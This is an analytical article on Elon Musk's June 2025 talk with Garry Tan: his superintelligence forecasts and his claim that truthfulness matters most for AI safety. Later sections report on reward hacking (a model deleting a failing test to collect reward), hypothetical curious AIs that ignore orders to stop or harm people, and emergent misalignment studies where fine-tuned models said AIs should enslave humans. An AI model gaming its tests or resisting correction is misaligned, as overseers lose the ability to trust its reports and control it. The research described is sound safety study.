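# Elon Musk's conversation with Garry Tan at Y Combinator's AI Startup School, June 2025

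## The conversation and its setting

In June 2025 Elon Musk spoke for about fifty minutes with Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, before an audience of computer science students in San Francisco. Musk then ran the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and xAI, an AI company that makes a family of models called Grok. He spent much of the talk recounting his business career. He also made three claims about AI: that digital superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026, that strict adherence to truth matters most for AI safety, and that machines will one day hold almost all intelligence.

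Superintelligence usually means an AI that outperforms people at mental work in general. A chess program does not qualify because it can only play chess. Researchers also use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for something less demanding, a machine that can understand or learn the tasks a person can. In the conversation, Musk defined digital superintelligence more strictly, as a machine smarter than any human at anything.

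### The event

Y Combinator is an accelerator, a firm that gives very young companies money and advice in return for a share of ownership. Tan, whose job includes promoting the firm, told the Economic Club that it began as an experiment by Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston and now produces dozens of billion-dollar companies a year. It funds hundreds of companies annually through an online application form, according to Stanford eCorner's *Unconventional Advice for Founders [Entire Talk]* (2023). Before he became its president and chief executive, Tan co-founded an early-stage investment fund, Initialized Capital, and a blogging service, Posterous, which Twitter bought.

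AI Startup School was new in 2025. Tan announced it on LinkedIn that winter, as Entrepreneur India reported in *Y Combinator Launches AI Startup School to Foster Next-Gen AI Entrepreneurs* (2025). In *Join us at AI Startup School*, Y Combinator advertised a free two-day conference on 16 and 17 June for undergraduates, graduate students and recent graduates in computer science, AI, applied mathematics, robotics and similar fields. The organisers picked every attendee by hand, on evidence such as published papers or the number of people using something the applicant had built, and offered up to $500 towards flights. Besides Musk, the speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

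Sources differ on how many students came, but Y Combinator's announced figure of 2,000 is the better one to use. Devesh Kumar, one of about twenty-six who went from Brown University, writes in *Providence To San Francisco* (2026) that 2,500 were invited, and the blogger fedecarg also gives 2,500 in *YC's First AI Startup School*. One figure may count invitations and the other attendance. The 2026 edition drew a little over 6,000 people, which Y Combinator described as more than three times the previous year's crowd, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Y Combinator’s Startup School 2026 Draws More Than 6,000 AI Founders*. That comparison is only correct if the 2025 crowd was close to 2,000.

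The students filled a warehouse on a San Francisco pier, and Musk spoke to them remotely. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Shares Best Advice With AI Engineers, Do This…* (2025), a news item from the week of the event, reports the remote link. Podex's *Digital Superintelligence, Multiplanetary Life, and How to Be Useful ft. Elon Musk* places him on stage, and Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025) has him sitting down with Tan in San Francisco. The news item is more reliable on this point because it mentions the link as a detail of the day, whereas the other two are digests of the talk's contents, and a summariser could easily write "on stage" without checking.

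The conversation more likely took place on 16 June than on 17 June, the date Founderboat gives. Benzinga's article, which draws on an earlier Mashable story, is stamped 20:44 on 17 June, without a time zone. If the stamp is in Universal Time, it was 1:44 p.m. in San Francisco. A talk that morning would have left barely enough time for Mashable to publish its story and Benzinga to write its own, though the evidence does not rule it out. Y Combinator published the recording on YouTube later that month.

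### Musk and AI before the talk

Musk had been warning about AI for more than a decade. His best-known line on the subject, from 2014, is *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, which Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as a headline. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory.

Musk explained his reasons in a September 2016 interview, which Y Combinator published as Altman's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016). Altman was then president of Y Combinator, the post Tan now holds, and Musk's partner in OpenAI. Musk told him that AI was probably the single biggest thing likely to affect humanity in the near term. He worried mostly that someone would use a very powerful system badly, or that a dictator or an intelligence agency would steal it from well-meaning owners. He did not expect an AI to turn on people of its own accord "right off the bat". The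 best remedy he could think of was to spread the technology so widely that "no one company or small set of individuals has control" of it, and he gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI.

The second half of the plan in the 2016 interview was a faster connection between brain and machine. Musk thought that phones and computers already make people "effectively superhuman", but that the slow connection holds them back. In his view, if anyone who wanted a fast enough connection could have one, people would merge with AI, and the problem of controlling it would go away, because "we are the AI, collectively". Neuralink, the brain-implant company Musk went on to found, is working on that connection.

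Musk left OpenAI's board a few years after its founding and became a critic of the company. In March 2023 he signed a public call for a six-month pause on some AI development. In April, Fortune (2023) reported, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT named "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI". In July, before the six months were up, he launched xAI. According to McBride and Metz's *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens,’* (2023), xAI had twelve early staff including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. It had no product yet and aimed to build "a good AGI" whose overarching purpose would be to understand the universe. One of the twelve, Kyle Kosic, said that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities". His remark echoes the worry of 2016, when Musk had wanted AI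 in everyone's hands. xAI was a narrower remedy, since it added only one more competitor.

In early 2025 Musk was the public face of the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), while still running Tesla. On 1 May he was talking publicly about doing both jobs at once, as Price reported in *The mystery of Elon Musk’s future deepens* (2025). According to 21CTO's *Elon Musk Says Super‑Intelligent AI Is Coming Within a Year*, he was a special government employee for 130 days, ending on 28 May. He spoke to the students less than three weeks later.

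### How xAI trains a model like Grok

Understanding some of what Musk told the students requires knowing how a language model is trained. In the first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems or answers questions, a person or a program scores its answers, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, that is, to work through a problem in steps before it answers.

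xAI was shifting its effort from the first stage to the second at the time of the talk. Musk said that the company was training Grok 3.5, with a heavy emphasis on reasoning. The next big release, on 10 July, went by the name of Grok 4. Fortune (2025) described a progression from next-word prediction in Grok 2, through pre-training in Grok 3, to reasoning in Grok 4. (Next-word prediction *is* pre-training, so the first two steps are better read as one method at growing scale.) Jimmy Ba of xAI remarked at the July launch that twelve months earlier even Grok 2 had been only a concept.

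### The course of the conversation

The recording opens with a short series of edited highlights, beginning with the forecast of superintelligence. Roger's Note, a Chinese translation of the whole conversation, shows that music and Tan's welcome follow. Founderboat reported that Musk opened with the prediction, evidently mistaking the highlights for the start of the talk. In the conversation itself, all three claims come late, after a long discussion of companies.

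Tan began by asking whether there had been a moment when Musk decided he had to build something great. Musk answered that he had only wanted to build something useful. When Tan described the audience as engineers and AI researchers, Musk said he preferred the word "engineer" for nearly all of that work. They discussed Zip2, his first company, which put maps and directories on the early web, and then PayPal. Tan compared the students to Musk in 1995, as young people who understood a technology that the heads of established companies did not.

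Musk also discussed his government work in Washington. He called it a side quest from which he had returned to the main one and, in 21CTO's account, likened it to cleaning a beach with a tsunami of AI on the way. He said politics is mostly noise, whereas someone who builds rockets or writes software has to seek the truth as hard as possible, because nobody can fool mathematics and physics. He was talking about engineering when he first brought up truth, well before anyone mentioned AI safety, and he later applied the idea to AI.

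Musk then discussed the early years of SpaceX and Tesla and gave the students advice. He told them to be useful, and to measure usefulness by how much good a thing does each person multiplied by the number of people it reaches. He had given Altman the same formula nine years earlier. He also warned that a person whose ego far exceeds their ability loses the feedback that reality provides, which he compared to breaking a reinforcement-learning loop in AI training.

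Tan asked Musk how he reasons from first principles, and Musk gave the example of the computing centre that xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. The company wanted 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working together on a single training run. Suppliers estimated that this would take 18 to 24 months, but Musk thought xAI would be unable to compete unless it finished in six. He broke the job into a building, electricity, cooling and wiring. The building was a disused Electrolux appliance factory with 15 megawatts of power, but the chips needed 150, so xAI placed rented generators along one side. Along the other, it placed about a quarter of the mobile cooling equipment in the United States. During training, the power draw could fall by half within a tenth of a second, faster than the generators could follow, so xAI used Tesla batteries with modified software to smooth out the swings. Musk said that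 by June 2025 the site held 230,000 chips of three types, and that xAI was about to switch on another 110,000 at a second centre nearby. The story shows that he thought AI was limited by construction, which he believed he could speed up.

Tan then asked whether pre-training still worked and whether whoever had the biggest model would win. Musk listed talent, the scale of the hardware and the skill to use it, access to unusual data, and a way of reaching users as factors. He added that developers had nearly run out of good text written by people and would have to train on synthetic text, which AI models generate. The difficulty, he said, is telling whether a generated passage is true or a hallucination, which is a fluent but false statement.

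The talk then moved from data to robots. Musk admitted that he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots for years because he did not want to make the *Terminator* films come true. He changed his mind when he decided that others would build them regardless, and that he could either watch or take part. Tan did not press him on this argument, which is common among people who build AI while calling it dangerous and assumes that one more entrant does not make the race faster or riskier.

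Tan asked how AI, robots and the settlement of other planets fit together over the next ten, twenty or hundred years. Musk discussed the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, a self-sustaining settlement on Mars, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such an old and large universe shows no sign of anyone else. One explanation is that civilisations destroy themselves once their technology reaches a certain level, and Tan asked what the engineers in the room could do to prevent that. Musk named nuclear war as the first thing to avoid, then spoke of building benevolent AI. He said that in building it, it is extremely important to hold strictly to the truth, including truths that are politically unwelcome. His intuition was that an AI becomes dangerous when its makers force it to believe what is false.

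Tan then said he was relieved that several companies had strong models, because he most feared a fast rise in AI under one person's control. Musk agreed and predicted perhaps five to ten "deep intelligences", about four of them in the United States. In 2016 Musk had said that control of AI by a small set of people was itself very dangerous. He now expected a small set, but took comfort that there would be more than one.

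Tan asked whether these systems would do scientific research or attack each other. Musk said possibly both. He hoped they would discover new physics and was sure they would invent new technology. He then said that digital superintelligence was very close, and that if it did not come in 2025, it would come in 2026 for sure. Nobody had asked him for a date, and he gave no argument for it. When Tan asked how to steer towards abundance, Musk said that a good outcome was likely but put the chance of annihilation at 10 to 20 per cent. He repeated that truth matters most for safety, this time adding empathy for humanity and for life.

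The next question was about Neuralink, and in his answer Musk dropped the second half of the 2016 plan without saying so. By then, five people had implants and could control computers and phones by thought at roughly the speed of an able-bodied user. But Musk said superintelligence did not need Neuralink and would come long before the implants could strengthen human minds on a large scale. He said implants might at least help people appreciate superintelligence better.

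In his last substantial question, Tan said that Grok could already talk and reason, perhaps at an IQ of 130, and would soon do much better. He asked what the students should do over the next five to ten years to stay creators and not end up "below the API line", in jobs where software gives the orders. Musk did not really answer. He said that people speak of a "singularity" because nobody can see past it, and that human minds will at some point make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence, and perhaps a billionth in a civilisation that uses the full energy of its star. Humanity would then have been a biological bootloader, the small program that starts a larger one.

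Musk closed by telling the students again to be useful and to work on truthful AI. He also invited them to apply to xAI, whose goal, he said, was to make Grok the most truth-seeking AI. His safety advice was thus also a recruiting pitch to some 2,000 of the people an AI company would most like to hire. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had said SpaceX was trying to buy its way into relevance in AI and had called xAI "a complete train wreck". Hoffman has been on the board of Microsoft, a competitor, for a decade, but he credited the description to Musk himself.

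## The forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2026

Musk told the students that superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and would "for sure" arrive by the end of 2026. He put no odds on the 2026 prediction, although he put odds on human annihilation moments later.

### Two meanings of "anything"

Musk defined superintelligence as smarter than any human at anything, which is ambiguous. "Anything" could mean at least one thing, as in "Is she good at anything?", so that a machine would qualify by beating everyone at a single task. It could also mean everything, as in "She can do anything," which would require the machine to beat everyone at every task.

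He probably meant every thing. If he had meant at least one thing, the forecast would have been true long before he made it, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In April 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, interpreted a similar statement of Musk's the same way. Marcus took it to mean that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do, so a single counterexample would refute it.

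People also use the word in a sense between the two. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, says superintelligence is generally defined as AI with intellect beyond human capability. A machine might meet that definition by doing one very hard thing that no person has managed, such as making a great discovery, though winning at chess would not count. Musk did not define superintelligence this way in June 2025, but by November 2026 he was using the word in this sense.

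### What Musk had to go on

Musk did not explain how he arrived at the date, which was odd in a talk where he recommended reasoning from first principles. He came closest to giving grounds for it earlier in the conversation, when he discussed xAI's computing centre in Memphis, the supply of training data and the next version of Grok.

xAI set out to build its Memphis cluster in six months, though its suppliers thought it would take at least 18 months. Crews laid the network cables in four shifts around the clock, and xAI later doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips.

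The hardest electrical problem came from how large models train. Each chip does its share of a calculation, then all the chips pause to exchange results before the next step, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. In August 2024 Musk compared this to an orchestra that can go from loud to quiet in less than a second, and Tesla (2025) reprinted the comparison in slides for the Texas grid operator. He put the swings at 10 to 20 megawatts, several times a second. The sudden drop by half that he described to the students would be larger, at 75 megawatts on a 150-megawatt load.

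Tesla's Megapacks, the batteries that smoothed these swings, are each the size of a shipping container. They charge when the chips pause and discharge when the chips resume, so the load on the generators stays nearly level. Meta's engineers had the same problem and wrote a command that makes idle chips run dummy calculations. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that would waste tens of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year at a site drawing a gigawatt. The Memphis site later got a 150-megawatt substation, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Megapacks powers the xAI Colossus supercomputer*. The substation answered some of environmental groups' criticism of the site's gas turbines.

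All this is decent evidence that xAI could obtain computing power faster than its suppliers thought possible, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026. To predict that date from computing power, Musk would have needed to know how much smarter a model becomes with each addition of hardware, and how far the best model still was from the best people. In his own example of first-principles reasoning, he told the students that a rocket's raw materials, such as aluminium and carbon fibre, cost only 1 or 2 per cent of what rockets have historically cost. He therefore knew how much room there was for savings, but nobody has a comparable list of what it takes to build an AI that outdoes every human.

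Musk came closer to an argument in a live interview with the manager of Norway's oil fund, which NBIM's *Elon Musk* dates to 8 April 2024. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* quotes him as saying that the hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months, and that many software breakthroughs came on top. Tenfold every nine months would be more than twentyfold a year. He was talking about the whole world's hardware, but xAI's own expansion was slower. Its number of chips grew by a factor of 2.3 in about a year, or 3.4 with the second centre. Each newer chip does more work, which narrows the gap to tenfold growth but probably does not close it. Even with a correct growth rate, one cannot date superintelligence without knowing how much hardware it needs.

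His remarks about synthetic data suggest, if anything, a later date, because such data is much harder to check in some subjects than in others. In mathematics and programming, a developer can have a model attempt millions of problems, use another program to discard the wrong answers, and train on the rest. No program can do that for a novel or a business strategy. The reasoning that xAI was teaching Grok 3.5 is also easiest to train where a program can score the answers. From what Musk said, one might have expected AI with uneven abilities, superhuman first in whatever a computer can check, which is a fair description of AI in late 2026.

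Fortune reported that at the launch of Grok 4, a month after the talk, Musk called the model smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously. Graduate students are not the best people in their disciplines, so even by Musk's own account, xAI's newest model was still some way short of his definition of superintelligence.

### Musk's record of forecasts

Musk has often predicted that AI will overtake humanity, but what he expects to arrive has varied. The Independent and other papers carried his July 2020 forecast, which The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020) summarised as AI overtaking people by 2025. Wadhwa and Marcus recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* that in May 2022 he tweeted a prediction about AGI to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter. He gave the Norwegian interview in April 2024, and that October he made two more forecasts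 at an investment summit in Riyadh (Fortune, 2024).

The July 2026 forecast comes from Musk's interview with the editor of The Economist, which the magazine published as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The last two items in the table are posts on X. Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) reproduces the August post, and GeenStijl's Dutch blog post *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026) embeds the November one.

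| Date | What was to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Within five years, so by mid-2025 |
| May 2022 | AGI | By 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | AI exceeding all humans combined | About 2029 |
| October 2024 | AI able to do anything a human can | Between late 2025 and late 2026 |
| October 2024 | AI able to do what all humans can do combined | About three years after that |
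| June 2025 | Digital superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" |
| July 2026 | AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Already here |

When Musk spoke to the students, his 2020 forecast was weeks from expiring. His April 2024 forecast expired six months after the talk. Since 2024 the predicted date has mostly stayed between one and two years away. It was 21 months away in April 2024, 18 in June 2025 and 16 in August 2026. Over the 29 months from the first of these forecasts to the last, Musk pushed the date back by 24 months. He also moved his date for AI surpassing all humans combined from about 2029 to about 2031.

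Musk's August 2026 post changed the content of the forecast as well as the date, so Marcus is a little unfair to say that Musk only quietly pushed back the date. The post excludes work that involves "shaping atoms", which makes the forecast easier to satisfy, but it requires superhuman performance at every digital task, which is a demanding standard. The cautious forecast from 2022 has held up best. It has three years left, and it looks much more plausible now than when Marcus attacked it.

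Marcus (2022) drafted an offer to bet $100,000 within days of the tweet, and the stake grew to $500,000 as other people joined in. VentureBeat reported that he listed five things AI would still be unable to do by 2029. In April 2024 he offered to bet Musk $1 million that no AI would surpass the smartest individual humans by the end of 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not reply, and his staff did not answer the Wall Street Journal's questions about it. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million after the August 2026 post and again received no response.

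Marcus did find an opponent for his bet in Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The terms in Marcus's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that AI does not lose merely because nobody has tried. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI had solved approximately zero of the ten tasks. He was scoring his own bet, and he wrote before that autumn's mathematical results.

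Marcus thinks Musk makes these forecasts to drive up his companies' share prices. The forecasts have consistently been too early, which helps someone selling AI, and the June 2025 talk ended with an invitation to apply for jobs at xAI. But sincerely overestimating how soon AI will advance would produce much the same record, and Musk was just as premature in 2020, three years before xAI existed, when he presented such machines mainly as a danger.

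### How the forecast stands in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Many people considered this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. It is close to unreadable. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking; the real figure is 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

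Musk responded on 22 November with the post in the last row of the table: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." In another post that day he explained that many theorems had depended on the hypothesis being true, and that the proof removes this condition. He called the proof another stunning achievement of superintelligence, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026). In a post twelve weeks earlier, he had forecast AI that is superhuman at everything digital for the end of 2027. That forecast is compatible with his claim that superintelligence had arrived only if he had stopped using the word to mean beating everyone at everything and now meant doing something extraordinary.

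EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* (2026) reports Musk saying that a proof of the hypothesis would meet his definition of superintelligence. His case would be stronger if he had set this test before he knew the result, but the article, published on 7 December, gives no date for the remark.

People dispute how far the proof counts as a machine outdoing humanity. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that it does not amount to AGI, because a gifted mathematician guided Claude for months. This is a good point about the Riemann proof but a weaker one about AI in general. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's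 size. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

Marcus's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that Claude could rely on Lean to catch every error and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and nothing like that exists for medicine, business or robotics. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, an amazing feat that did not carry over to much else. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky says the methods should extend to anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Both men think AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how many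 important problems can be checked that way.

If superintelligence means being better than people at everything, the evidence is clearly against its having arrived. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the work of writing code that serves models to users. But the overall figure had doubled since March, from 23 per cent. At that pace, Musk's new date of late 2027 is less far-fetched than Marcus makes it sound.

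Robot control provides a second, weaker counterexample. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose models could control a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. But controlling a body is arguably not a matter of intelligence, and a person using the same controls might not succeed every time either. Marcus's 2024 examples of things AI could not do included several physical tasks, such as cleaning an unfamiliar house, although he had described the bet as being about intellectual work. His examples of writing a prize-worthy novel or a biography free of invented facts fit the bet better, and in September 2026 he maintained that AI still fell short at both.

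The Korea Daily reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks AI still lacks practical know-how and the systems to put it to use, and that intelligence is no longer the obstacle. He may be right, but knowing how a particular hospital or factory works is a large part of running it well, so this shortfall also counts against AI meeting the strict definition. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Wang in its headline. Musk had said on the same day that superintelligence was already here.

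With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast in its most natural sense will almost certainly fail, as Musk all but conceded in his August post. In the looser sense of a machine that does something at the highest level of human intellectual work, it came true six weeks before the deadline. Musk deserves some credit for that, since according to Yudkowsky, forecasters were still expecting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 a week before it appeared.

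### Several leading systems, and few implants

Musk predicted five to ten leading systems, about four of them American, with none able to pull far ahead of the rest. That prediction has held up well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models in December 2026. Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, compete with them, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. There are three or five leading American systems, depending on whether one counts Meta's and SpaceX's, and the total is within Musk's range.

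Two companies independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, which is good evidence that nobody is far ahead. The Korea Daily reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to speed up its own development and bring an avalanche of advances in basic training methods by 2027. If one company reached that point some months before the others, though, a small lead might grow quickly.

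Musk's remaining prediction, that superintelligence would come long before brain implants were common, was a safe one. He argued that people produce less than one bit of information per second, averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and hardly anyone produces that many symbols. Implants might raise the rate enormously. But Neuralink's few users in June 2025 all had severe paralysis, and a device that requires brain surgery was not going to reach the general public in eighteen months. Even if superintelligence in the strict sense takes several years longer than Musk said, it could easily arrive before implants are common.

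## Truthfulness as the first principle of AI safety

Musk told the students that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods is dangerous, but he presented this as an intuition and did not explain why truth should matter more for safety than anything else. He gave most of the missing reasoning in other remarks, made before and after the talk.

### How false beliefs could make an AI dangerous

Musk starts from his point that engineers cannot fool mathematics and physics. An AI that designs rockets or looks for new physics will not be able to fool them either, and he thinks training it to give politically acceptable answers makes it unfit for that work.

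So far this shows only that a deluded AI would be a poor engineer. A poor engineer can hurt people by accident, but people usually fear a superintelligence that is very good at achieving its goals, and false beliefs should make it worse at that. Musk needs another reason to think false beliefs would make such a machine harmful, and the reason he gives is contradiction.

Musk told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath in late 2025 that an AI learning from the internet absorbs many lies and then has trouble reasoning, because the lies are incompatible with reality. He added that forcing an AI to believe untrue things can make it "go insane", according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI*. At a Tesla owners' event in Texas on 10 October 2026, he said that an AI required by its developers to accept two contradictory principles will either reach untenable conclusions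 or get stuck, 凤凰网 reported.

In classical logic he has a point, since a machine that followed the rules strictly could prove anything from a single contradiction. Suppose that the moon is made of rock and also that it is not. The first statement implies that either the moon is made of rock or people should die, because an "either/or" statement needs only one true half. The second statement rules out the first half, so people should die. Language models do not reason this way. They learn from an internet full of people contradicting each other, and they mostly handle these contradictions as people do, by keeping track of who believes what.

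Musk's favourite illustration is HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The notes in *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* show him already using it in a March 2024 interview with Peter Diamandis. He explained it more fully to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith without letting them learn what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead. Musk takes this to mean that people should not make an AI lie.

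HAL is an odd example of the danger of false beliefs, because in this telling it has none. Its two orders don't contradict each other either, since it can obey both by killing the astronauts, and it has no third order to keep them alive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, reads the story as a case of an AI giving people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, which fits better. Musk's reading has some basis, because the trouble began with an order to conceal something. But that supports a rule against giving an AI secrets to keep from the people who depend on it, which is different from the rule he gave the students.

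### Knowing the truth, telling it and meaning well

Musk uses "truth" for both accuracy and honesty, and he hopes good aims will accompany them. An AI could have any of these without the others. For example, a swindler may know exactly what a house is worth and lie about it, while a loyal but poorly informed adviser may sincerely give bad advice.

Accurate beliefs help with almost any aim, so they do little to guarantee a good one. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* notes that people most often want the truth in order to make useful predictions, and a poisoner needs those as much as a doctor does. Patel raised the same problem with Musk, using the example of physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. They discovered new science, so they must have been good at finding the truth about physics, but nobody would have wanted them to become ever more powerful for that reason.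 Musk answered that a scientist inside such a system does not necessarily believe in it, and mentioned the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had been on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped the Nazis anyway. Musk's example rather supports Patel, since von Braun understood rocketry well and his missiles still hit London.

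Honesty is a better reason to put truth near the top. People cannot check everything a very capable system does, but if it honestly reports what it has done and what it intends, they can correct it before it does harm. Patel raised a difficulty with making systems honest. In reinforcement learning, a model that fails a programming task can sometimes still collect the reward by deleting the test that would have exposed the failure. Developers can catch this "reward hacking" now, but Patel doubted that they would catch it in an engine too complicated for people to understand.

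Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier." An engine either works or does not, and no AI can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could still fool people about what it did with physics. An engine may run perfectly and still contain something its designers never asked for. Musk granted that people want more than working technology. He then proposed tools for looking inside a model and tracing a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin in training, and praised Anthropic's work on this. His answer is sensible, but in giving it he abandoned the idea that contact with reality alone would keep an AI honest.

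### Curiosity as a substitute for morality

Musk has relied mainly on curiosity to give AI good aims. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it, Fortune reported. When he launched xAI that July, he described a "maximally curious" and truth-seeking AI that would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming morality directly, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

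The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the motive but thought the plan would fail, and that the result would be worse if it succeeded. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but their curiosity usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity happy and half miserable to compare them. It might lose interest in people once it had learned all it wanted from them, or decide that simulating them took fewer resources than keeping them alive.

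Alexander's other objection is that developers can't tell what aim a model has picked up in training. They reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different aims produce that behaviour. He imagines an AI that explores jungles and sends probes to Neptune because its aim is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might prefer to empty the solar system, since an empty one is easy to know completely. Alexander concludes that developers should first get AIs to follow orders. An obedient AI that has been told to be curious can still be told to stop, whereas an AI whose deepest aim is curiosity has no reason to listen.

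Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with him on both points in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that training an AI to state truths does not make it care about truth. They also think that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths, and the resources that keep them alive could go into research.

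Musk has since added to the list. He told Kamath that the three most important things for an AI are truth, beauty and curiosity, and explained beauty only by saying that you know it when you see it. He argued to Patel that understanding the universe includes wanting to see where humanity goes, and that Earth is more interesting than Mars, which has "a bunch of rocks". Patel objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks but still less interesting than whatever an AI could make out of them. Musk replied that wiping out humanity would only slightly increase the number of identical robots, while losing all the information that humanity holds.

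Mowshowitz asks why the robots would have to be identical. An AI that valued variety could build varied ones. He thinks Musk treats a goal as a rule of thumb that points a company in roughly the right direction, and that this habit misleads him about a machine that pursues a goal as far as it can. The criticism is fair, because Musk compares humanity only with rocks and robots, while an AI would compare it with everything else it could do with the same matter. It is less certain that real AIs will pursue any single goal so relentlessly, and Alexander called some of his own scenarios overdramatic.

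Musk does not claim certainty. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying is better than not trying. He also said he would remind Grok to care about expanding human consciousness, although curiosity was supposed to make such instructions about values unnecessary. The empathy he mentioned to the students is also a value beyond curiosity. If an AI had empathy for humanity, most of Alexander's objections would be much weaker, but so would the claim that truth matters most.

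### What happens when developers train a model on falsehoods

The ideal test of Musk's intuition would give a model false beliefs and check whether it becomes dangerous. Several experiments come close, and the best known seemed at first to confirm his intuition.

In February 2025 Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. Afterwards, about 20 per cent of the model's answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were malicious, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. *Nature* published an extended version in January 2026, in which misaligned answers reached 50 per cent in some cases.

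OpenAI's own researchers published a follow-up in the same week that Musk spoke. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that when models were fine-tuned on wrong advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, bad behaviour again spread to unrelated subjects. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that also appears when it processes the words of villains and other disreputable characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples reversed the misalignment.

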